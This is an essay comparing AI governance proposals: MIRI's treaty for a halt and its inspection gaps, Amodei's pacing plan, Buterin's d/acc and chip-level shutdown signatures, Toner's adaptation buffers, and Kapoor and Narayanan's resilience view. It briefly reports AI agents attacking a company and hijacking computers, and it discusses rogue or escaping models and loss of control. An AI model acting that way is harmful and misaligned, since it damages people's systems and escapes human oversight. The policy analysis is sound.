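Inspectors appear to stay just ahead of cheaters, but only at the exact cluster sizes in the table. A cluster of 90 H100s could finish a banned run in about 130 days, and inspectors might not find it until the second year. The inspection schedule also misses the treaty's own deadline, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s. Many chips are already hidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred clusters of 1,000. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably not produce anything dangerous with 2025 methods, so these gaps matter most if secret research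 has improved the methods.

Cheating would be hard at a declared site. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the operator's reported work. They could require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one. If the agency still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

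Verification is weakest at the sites that worry Hendrycks and colleagues most. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, a concession to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to spy inside a rival's military facilities, and they hope that whistleblowers, whom the treaty would offer asylum, will provide the missing information. A member could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites.

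Research is even harder to check. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and think a few hundred of them are essential, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. They concede that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

A member whose inspection request fails could still use force. Article XII allows a state with credible evidence of a violation to sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb the site, preferably after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. The state does not need permission first, but it must explain its reasons publicly, and the council reviews the action. A country can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence.

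The strikes the treaty would allow are close to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from rival powers anyway. The treaty would add a clear line, known in advance, and a promise not to retaliate when a strike meets its conditions. The precedents are not very encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm, the 2025 airstrikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, all against countries without nuclear weapons. They also note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working on its bomb despite sanctions. Nobody knows whether signing such a treaty would lead the United States to accept a Chinese strike on a data center in Texas.

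None of this makes a government want a halt. Armed forces could keep using existing models, which makes signing easier, but they would give up the better ones they hope for. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept that once they understand the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues admitted that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025, and they still wrote in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 that the political will did not exist. The draft therefore addresses much of the objection about distrust if both governments want to stop, but it does not yet address the case of a government that would rather win.

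Delay also makes verification harder. Under the draft, inspectors would mostly check whether people are training new models, because in August 2025 the existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. If people could use an existing model to do that research, inspectors would have to check what people were asking the models in every large data center to do. Scher and colleagues say these controls would be more intrusive.

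### Asking for time instead

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to ask for something milder. In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, asked for more time but not a ban. In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar request. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

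One of his reasons is that AI has begun to help build its successors, although not on its own. This could also make the treaty's inspections inadequate. His other reason is the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months more powerful agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A society could recover from that, terrible as it would be, so his case for slowing down does not depend on the claim that one superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe beyond recovery.

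Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. As Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports, Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also backed Amodei but thought that research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help against terrorists, who need access to a model, but not against a model that escapes from the company that built it.

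Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think even five years might not be enough. They would lift the halt only after researchers had been solving safety problems for years and agreed that their methods work.

It is also unclear how the democracies would get a year or two. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. By that estimate, if Chinese companies keep their pace, American companies would lose the lead whether they stopped for six months or worked at half speed for a year. A longer delay requires a larger lead or a Chinese slowdown. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting chip sales to China and guarding against the theft and copying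 of American models. The treaty instead offers China chips and an equal vote as reasons to join.

Neither government welcomed even the milder request. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Both replies fit what Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted about a moratorium.

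By November, Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for an AI law and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, companies can reduce the 10 percent risk in MIRI's argument while they keep building.

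In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for the superintelligence it is racing to build. Good results with current models cannot settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the fatal failure to come from a system far more capable than any developers have tested.

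## Defensive acceleration and the claim that AI cannot be held back

MIRI's treaty would require governments to hold back AI development for decades. Vitalik Buterin doubts that free societies can hold back any useful technology for that long. He would rather build defenses that keep working after a dangerous ability has spread.

Buterin first made the case for d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that people chasing profit will not automatically find the right direction. He wrote that opponents of technology see safety behind them and disaster ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind them and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, only some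 of them good.

### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a sequel to the first essay, gives the full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a sympathetic response, reduces the choice of technologies to two questions: whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers, and whether a small group can use it without waiting for a large one. A face mask does well on both counts, while a missile shield may help defenders but can only be built by a government.

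For biology, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. People download an update that lets a pocket air tester detect the new virus, and any modern clinic can make a vaccine from a published recipe. Filtered air does much to contain the outbreak, which ends within two months although only 60 percent of people follow the advice about masks and staying home.

His examples of hardware include solar panels and batteries, which could keep a town's lights on after an attacker shut down the national grid. As a defense against lies and manipulation, he points to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on whether something will happen and the price shows how likely they think it is.

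For software, he relies partly on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. This could end the race between programmers and hackers to find flaws first. If programmers prove that a program never reveals a password, hackers can't find a flaw that makes it reveal one, as long as the proof covers the whole program and the specification describes every way a password could leak.

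Vitalik Buterin argued in 2026 that an AI able to prove famous theorems could also prove that a very complicated program is secure, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. He called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided that people get organized. He also warned that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. Because his claim depends on people getting organized, it doesn't cover much of what worries Hendrycks and colleagues. A water plant that cannot install a simple fix will not soon replace all its software with a version proven secure.

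A proof can also rest on mathematics that later turns out to be weaker than people thought. In November 2026, Anthropic published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve some of the underlying problems. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that the method is faster only for keys far larger than anyone uses, so Anthropic did not consider it a practical threat. Buterin still called the findings serious and said the industry needed alternatives, at least as a backup.

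Funding may be a bigger problem. A vaccine recipe that anyone can copy is hard to sell, and Buterin concedes that avoiding central control undermines many ordinary ways of making a profit. The leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He proposes better ways of giving money away. Under a scheme he calls deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time, and AI models extend their judgments to comparisons no juror has made. He prefers comparisons because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. The scheme may divide money sensibly, but somebody has to provide it first. A government that wanted air filters in every school by 2030 would do better to pay for them from an ordinary budget.

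### Why he ties easy defense to freedom

Buterin would want defense to have the advantage over offense even if AI did not exist. He argues that democratic and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he contrasted island powers, which are more likely to value freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

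Buterin's other favorable examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands where many people long lived beyond the reach of states. He does not want the kind of defense that castles gave medieval lords, because castles protected them from their peasants as well as from their rivals. Similarly, excellent computer security would make a dictatorship harder for foreign spies to penetrate and for its own dissidents to expose. Easy defense helps free institutions when ordinary people can use it, so Buterin's theory has to specify that defense be decentralized.

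He also fears that a central protector would cause disasters of its own. He cites Covid, writing that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The first claim remains in dispute, but even without it, the second shows how one mistaken authority can mislead many countries at once.

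Buterin also worries about acceleration without defense. If attacking stays easy, either a catastrophe happens or somebody offers protection and never gives up the power that comes with it. This is a good argument against publishing every model and hoping for the best, and he directs it at people who call themselves d/acc but care little about defense.

In the interview he added that an advantage for offense in one field need not be fatal, because other fields can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, but he doubts that war as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. This reasoning suits an invading army, which has to move, eat, communicate and hold ground. It doesn't suit a terrorist, who needs only one method that works and could release a biological virus even if all software were perfectly secure.

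### The argument that restraint cannot last

Someone who accepts all this could still want to slow dangerous technologies down while people build defenses. Buterin gives two reasons against slowing technology in general. Technology and economic growth have done so much good that any delay is costly, and whoever cheats most will get ahead. He was not writing only about AI, but his second reason applies directly to a halt. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

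1. When others stop advancing a technology, anyone who finds a deniable way to continue gains an advantage over them.
2. Outside a totalitarian world, somebody will find such a way.
3. Restraint therefore fails eventually unless a totalitarian power enforces it.
4. A totalitarian power is too high a price for safety.
5. Good defenses keep protecting people after restraint has failed.
6. Lasting safety therefore has to come from defense.

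Many people who want to slow AI down accept something like the first premise. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted a statement backed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

The premise is weaker if the technology would kill whoever cheats. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first government to build a superintelligence would die along with everyone else, and a president who believed them would gain nothing by breaking a halt. A president who thought they were exaggerating might still cheat. Whether a halt lasts therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger, and new evidence could change their minds.

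The fifth premise is that an adequate defense exists. In 2023, Buterin took comfort from a historical pattern in which one generation of technology causes a problem, such as smog or damage to the ozone layer, and the next fixes it. Those problems did their harm slowly enough for people to notice and respond. If nothing can stop a hostile superintelligence, the argument shows only that restraint will fail, not that d/acc is likely to succeed.

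### The nuclear precedent

Buterin cites nuclear nonproliferation as a case in which restraint has worked so far. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them, and the number has stayed low without a totalitarian world government. Inspectors visit declared sites, suppliers control sales of sensitive equipment, and American promises of protection give Japan and South Korea less reason to want a bomb. Most states have decided that cheating is not worth the trouble, though a determined state can still cheat, as North Korea did.

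Defense has contributed very little to this record. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, nobody has built an impermeable missile shield. For about eighty years people have lived with a weapon they cannot reliably stop, depending on restraint, the threat of retaliation and some luck. Anyone who says that only defense lasts has to explain why this arrangement has lasted so long. It could still fail, though, and eighty years is short compared with "forever", the word Buterin uses.

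The nuclear precedent supports nonproliferation better than it supports a halt. The treaty allowed five countries to keep their weapons, and the two superpowers held tens of thousands of warheads during the Cold War. Controlling AI models that help people make viruses as well as the treaty controlled nuclear weapons would be an enormous success, but it would not satisfy MIRI, which wants a halt that never fails.

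AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons in two respects. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses power and prestige, but giving up AI would deprive its companies of a profitable product. Inspectors can count chips as they count uranium, but a finished model is a file, which is easy to copy and therefore harder to track.

### What a temporary delay is worth

Even if every halt eventually fails, some could last long enough for people to prepare, which would make them worth having. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, defends a proposed US–China slowdown on the grounds that coordination can work in the short term even if it later breaks down.

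That proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready when it arrives. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, write that even with this delay, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s and the slowdown would feel faster than any period in history. Buterin's objection about the harm of delay therefore has less force against a plan like this than against a policy of stopping economic growth. But people whom a more advanced system would have cured in 2032 would still be harmed by the delay.

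Cheating is a more serious problem. If ten companies agree to stop for three years and one secretly continues, it will have a three-year lead over the others when the agreement collapses. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had stopped. A halt that ends openly, with everyone resuming from about the same point, only delays the benefits. The case for a temporary halt therefore depends more on how quickly inspectors would catch a cheater than on how long the agreement might last.

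### How long a cap on computation would hold

A halt can fail if developers cheat, but better methods can also weaken it while everyone complies. A cap on training computation limits how much arithmetic developers can use, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less.

As of September 2025, the largest training run in the published estimates of Epoch AI, a research institute, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Take a cap of 10²⁴ as an illustration, which is also the main limit in MIRI's draft. A developer at the cap would have to make up a factor of

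5 × 10²⁶ / 10²⁴ = 500

If better methods divide the computation needed for a given result by r every year, the developer catches up after t years, where rᵗ = 500. Solving for t gives

t = ln 500 / ln r

| Yearly improvement in methods (r) | Years until a run at the cap matches the largest run of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 |
| 6× | 3.5 |
| 16× | 2.2 |
| 60× | 1.5 |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. The highest comes from a December 2025 MIRI analysis of how much less computation later developers need to match what an earlier model could do. A developer who is catching up can train on the answers of a stronger model, which helps explain why such rates can be so high. The rates in the other two rows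 lie between these.

Researchers measured these rates while almost anyone could work on better methods, publish them and test them on large clusters. A treaty that restricted research would probably reduce them. If the rate fell to 1.5× a year, the cap would hold for about 15 years. Because a cap could last anywhere from 1.5 to 15 years depending on the rate, MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computation. AI models that help with research would raise the rate. If they doubled it from 3× to 6×, a cap would last about two years less.

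The table shows the number of years until somebody could legally train a model as good as the best of 2025, not until anything catastrophic arrives. People would still have the 2025 models in the meantime, and they would need further improvements to build something more dangerous. If the largest run before the cap had used ten times as much computation, the cap would hold for two more years at 3× but only about seven more months at 60×.

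### The pause that Buterin would accept

Buterin says the best criticism of his first essay came from people worried about AI safety. They agreed that d/acc would be a fine plan if there were fifty years to carry it out, but they expected superintelligence within about six. So in 2025 he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and strong AI might be five years away. His answer departs somewhat from pure acceleration.

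He starts with liability, meaning that people who cause harm through AI can be sued for it. He would place much of it on users because they decide what a system does. Liable users would also prefer tools that keep checking what they want over agents that act alone. Some users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that build models or run them as a service partly liable. His most unusual idea is to make owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it on the way to causing a disaster. A cloud company that left its servers open would then share the liability, so it would have a reason to secure them beforehand.

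Liability works poorly against the worst outcomes. No one could sue after human extinction, and Buterin acknowledges that the threat of a lawsuit does not deter armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Making owners liable could also bankrupt a small hospital, although a law could exempt small institutions or help them pay for repairs.

If liability were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. In one version, every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every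 chip, so the bodies could not exempt one country's army from a shutdown. Consumer laptops would be exempt.

This differs from a fixed cap because governments would use it once, when warning signs appeared, and would not need to enforce the same limit for decades. It also gives people an advantage in a fight with a rogue AI agent, because a system that needs thousands of chips to run its copies would be much weaker with a hundredth of them, whatever its goals.

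The calculation for the compute cap gives a rough estimate of how long the effect of such a cut would last. If methods improve 3× a year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. At 60× a year, they would take about seven months and thirteen months. A 90 percent cut might therefore wear off before a two-year pause ended. These estimates are probably too short, since much of the remaining computing power would be in scattered laptops that are hard to combine for a large training run, and researchers would have fewer chips for testing ideas.

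The installation would have to start early. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, all the new chips contained the secure component, and nobody scrapped the old ones. Controlled chips would make up 90 percent of the stock after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after about 6.6. If the danger is five years away, governments would have to pass the law almost immediately, long before the warning signs that would lead them to use it.

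The all-or-nothing rule is also a problem for a program that depends on AI-assisted defense, because it would switch off the models that help scientists design vaccines and programmers repair software just when Buterin wants an emergency effort. MIRI's treaty would at least let people keep running existing models. Because every chip needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which makes each an obvious target for a blackmailer or a hostile government. Buterin could require fewer signatures, but that would make it harder to shut AI down.

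Buterin considers both measures temporary, since he expects anything possible on a supercomputer to become possible on a laptop about five years later. He and the AI Futures Project both accept that a temporary delay can be worthwhile. Buterin wants governments to prepare a short one in case the danger becomes acute, while the project wants a delay of many years.

### In 2026, a quarrel over who should lead

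Buterin's writing in 2026 has focused on who controls AI. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in February he called for choosing a positive direction over "undifferentiated acceleration" and recommended that people run models on their own machines. According to Blockchain Commons, he introduced the term "sanctuary technologies" in March, and the Ethereum Foundation adopted the theme in a 38-page mandate ten days later. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes sanctuary technologies as systems that provide safety and help people coordinate without taking away their freedom.

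In November he entered an argument with Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had criticized a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that people who think their company is building something that could end the world should stop and warn the public, even if its rivals continue. According to the blogger Zvi (thezvi), Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that careful companies that stop alone ruin the chances of the fallback, Plan C. Zvi thinks people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

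*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes Plan C as a race to get as far ahead of less careful companies as possible. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, the careful companies pause together, work on making one system safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Plan C starts from the same premise as Buterin's case against restraint, that others will continue if the conscientious stop, but it ends with a small group holding the most powerful AI in the world. The premise therefore does not determine whether to build defenses for everyone or race for a lead.

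Buterin's objection is moral as well as practical. Years ago Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin argues that Plan C betrays the ideal of using asymmetric weapons, since any group sure of its own goodness could adopt it. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his warning that several companies following the plan might come to see one another as threats. As an alternative, he suggested splitting a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no organization held the whole model. He has only medium confidence in his argument.

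He has also defended companies that publish their weights. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argued that open weights reduce closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. But by Alexander's test, a downloadable model that finds software flaws also looks like a symmetric weapon.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) favors many competing models and argues that defenders need broad access to secure their own sites. Asked about evidence that would alter this preference, he said it would change if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. MIRI does believe this, so their disagreement is mainly factual.

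In comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo raised the same worry with Buterin directly. He argued that the most powerful AI systems at any time must be trustworthy, although the world might survive misbehavior by weaker ones. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own scenario, starting with the defenses people could begin building now.

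## Resilience and the limited time that restriction buys

Buterin wants governments to be able to create a pause in an emergency. Helen Toner argues that every dangerous new ability already comes with a short pause, because at first only a few companies can build a model that has it and others need time to catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, she accepts that AI may soon help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models that could do so from spreading, especially for longer than a couple of years.

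### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed level of capability. The frontier is whatever the most advanced systems are at the time. Each year's best model costs more to train than the previous year's, so a government that wants to monitor the frontier has only a few very large projects to follow. A fixed level of capability might be the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive to train, but later models reach it for less, and a terrorist needs only one of them.

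The price of training a model to a given level of performance can fall quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the price falls tenfold every two years. A criminal group with $1 million could match it after four years. If governments track chips so well that the group has to pay ten times as much for computing, it would need six years. As with a cap on computation, the delay happens only once, because better methods keep lowering the cost. To keep the group out permanently, governments would have to make computing ten times more expensive for it again every two years, which would mean monitoring ever smaller purchases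 by ever more people. The group could also get the model sooner without training anything, if a company with $10 million matched it after two years and published the weights.

Toner illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which engineers keep finding ways to build a small bomb with less uranium and less enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching large uranium stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and they would still miss people.

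She acknowledges that none of this applies to frontier targets. Chip export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand. She doubts that location checks inside chips would do much against terrorists but thinks they might help verify a US–China agreement.

MIRI's treaty first targets the largest AI projects, since only they could come near superintelligence now. But it has to keep everyone from gaining the ability to build superintelligence for as long as the halt lasts, and better methods would make that ability cheaper to acquire too. Its rules on research and on clusters worth about $500,000 are the sort of intrusion Toner expects from any attempt to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach. Whether the intrusion is justified depends on the danger, and she does not claim that a superintelligence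 would be as survivable as a terrorist attack.

### What to do with the time

Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer, and she supports the common practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. Better forecasts let people start preparing earlier without restricting access to models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

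She suggests using the time restriction buys to train infrastructure operators, build the newest models' abilities into common security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She adds that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and that these examples sketch the scale of the right recommendations but are not the recommendations themselves.

The time that restriction buys may be enough to prepare for one threat but not another. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) think a few weeks of early access to Anthropic's hacking model might have been enough for the makers of important software. Vaccines, stockpiles and systems for spotting outbreaks take far longer to put in place, so a government that waits for a dangerous biology model before ordering them has probably waited too long.

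Toner doesn't promise that her approach will work. If several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a crisis between great powers, she does not "particularly like our chances". A single threat could do huge damage if infrastructure operators are very slow to change their security practices. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

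She also excludes AI takeover from the argument. People have a long record of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of bad actors but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when questioned, want something close to her own view, such as a delay of a year or two before anyone publishes a new ability. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues do mean indefinite restriction, but the appendix to their paper treats restriction as temporary, which suggests their view is closer to hers than she thinks.

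### Reducing harm after an ability has spread

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to find such defenses. They divide the path to an AI disaster into five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. The levers Hendrycks and colleagues describe mostly act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the three later stages "adaptation," a word they take from climate policy, where some money goes to cutting emissions and some to living with a warmer planet. By one estimate they cite, adaptation receives 27 percent of climate finance.

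Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write personalized emails that trick employees into giving him access to their company's files.

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to.
- **Defense** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Software can flag suspicious messages, and the company can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens its most sensitive files.
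- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't easily tell which designs to trust.

None of these measures requires the company to know which model wrote the email or where the criminal got the model. They would work just as well against a patient human fraudster. For an attack on infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and regular drills for restarting the grid.

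As with masks and air filters in an epidemic, several imperfect measures can add up. Suppose that avoidance prevents half of the attempts, defense stops 80 percent of the rest, and remedies remove 70 percent of the damage from those that succeed. The remaining damage is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

or 3 percent of what it would have been. A restriction that keeps the model from nine criminals in ten would reduce this to 0.3 percent, and a leak would put it back at 3 percent. In a country that relied on the restriction alone, the same leak would raise the damage from 10 percent to 100 percent. The calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. A better model may write more convincing emails and also be quicker to spot the false documents, in which case several could weaken at once.

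Adaptation also has to keep up with new AI abilities. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this, which differs slightly from the usual sense of withstanding an attack and recovering. They cite smoking as an example of how slow the cycle can be, since societies took decades to act on dangers they already understood.

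They are more willing than Toner to apply adaptation to loss of control. But they consider a gradual case in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI, and people still have time to require human approval or remove a harmful system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a loss of control that leaves people no time to respond.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner and oppose nearly all nonproliferation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades while people remained in control. They accept that criminals and terrorists will use AI, but they think the main defenses belong where attacks happen, because a request often doesn't show how the model's answer will be used. A request for a persuasive email, for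 example, could come from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browsers and trained employees have a better chance of catching the fraud.

This works well for email and less well for virology, where far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for dangerous help and a company can check who they are. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that biology is the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could enable a catastrophe just by lowering the skill needed to make a pathogen. It allows that Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusions about resilience may still hold. They would answer that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put obstacles at each step.

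The journalist Derek Thompson admired the 2025 essay but asked what would happen if it was wrong. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees that growth and employment look ordinary so far, and that locks and lockpicks, or viruses and antivirus software, have reached an equilibrium before. But he worries that AI that writes its own successors could develop frightening abilities faster than laws and institutions can respond. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he also points to hacking, biology, and abilities that surprise even the companies that build the models. He could understand a plan that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market, and he concludes that AI is abnormal enough to call for one.

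Surprise is a serious problem for anyone who relies on adaptation buffers, since people can't prepare for an ability they don't expect. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe Anthropic's Mythos as an example, in which strong hacking abilities emerged from training a model to write software. But the abilities first appeared inside one company, where testers could look for them before release. Surprise is therefore a good reason to test models and delay some releases, but a weaker reason for permanent restriction, which falling costs make hard to maintain whether or not anyone expected the ability.

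Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in a May 2026 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and relies on emergency powers instead of ordinary lawmaking. They don't rule out extraordinary measures but want a strong justification for them. The June ban on Mythos, which lasted only a few weeks, would rank high by these criteria. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the administration imposed it over a vulnerability that, by Anthropic's account, many openly available models shared.

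Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument against nonproliferation is that AI has no physical chokepoint. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are well known, and they think well-equipped adversaries can match the leading models within months.

Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that chips are the chokepoint. Much of this dispute arises because the two sides have different targets in mind. Chips are a bottleneck for someone who wants to train the strongest model in the world, but they hardly constrain an extortion gang that only has to run a finished one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard American controls on chip exports as a modest policy on which reasonable people can differ, but they think the controls do little to keep an ability from becoming widely available.

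They also call nonproliferation brittle because it rests on a single barrier. A leak or a cheaper way to train models could break it, and the damage would be worse if people had neglected other defenses. Calling it a single barrier is a little unfair to Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose several safeguards, but one capable open-weight model gets around all of them.

Governments would have to extend the restrictions to keep them effective. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters would also accept mandatory approval for every new model or limits on where AI researchers may travel. They recall that the US government once controlled the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The episode shows that officials can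 misjudge which technology is dangerous, but the comparison with AI is limited because nobody could have used encryption software to start an epidemic.

### What happened with fuzzers

Kapoor and Narayanan have a closer precedent for hacking. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes, which often reveal flaws an intruder could use. For years, fuzzers and related tools have searched for flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Governments did not restrict them. Software makers ran them on their own products, and the tools became a normal part of defense. The makers had the advantage that they could see the code and usually fix what they found.

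Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers briefly had a large advantage in the internet's early years, when fifteen-year-olds knocked leading shopping sites and search engines offline. They concede that government action might have reduced the harm, so the precedent doesn't show that doing nothing is best.

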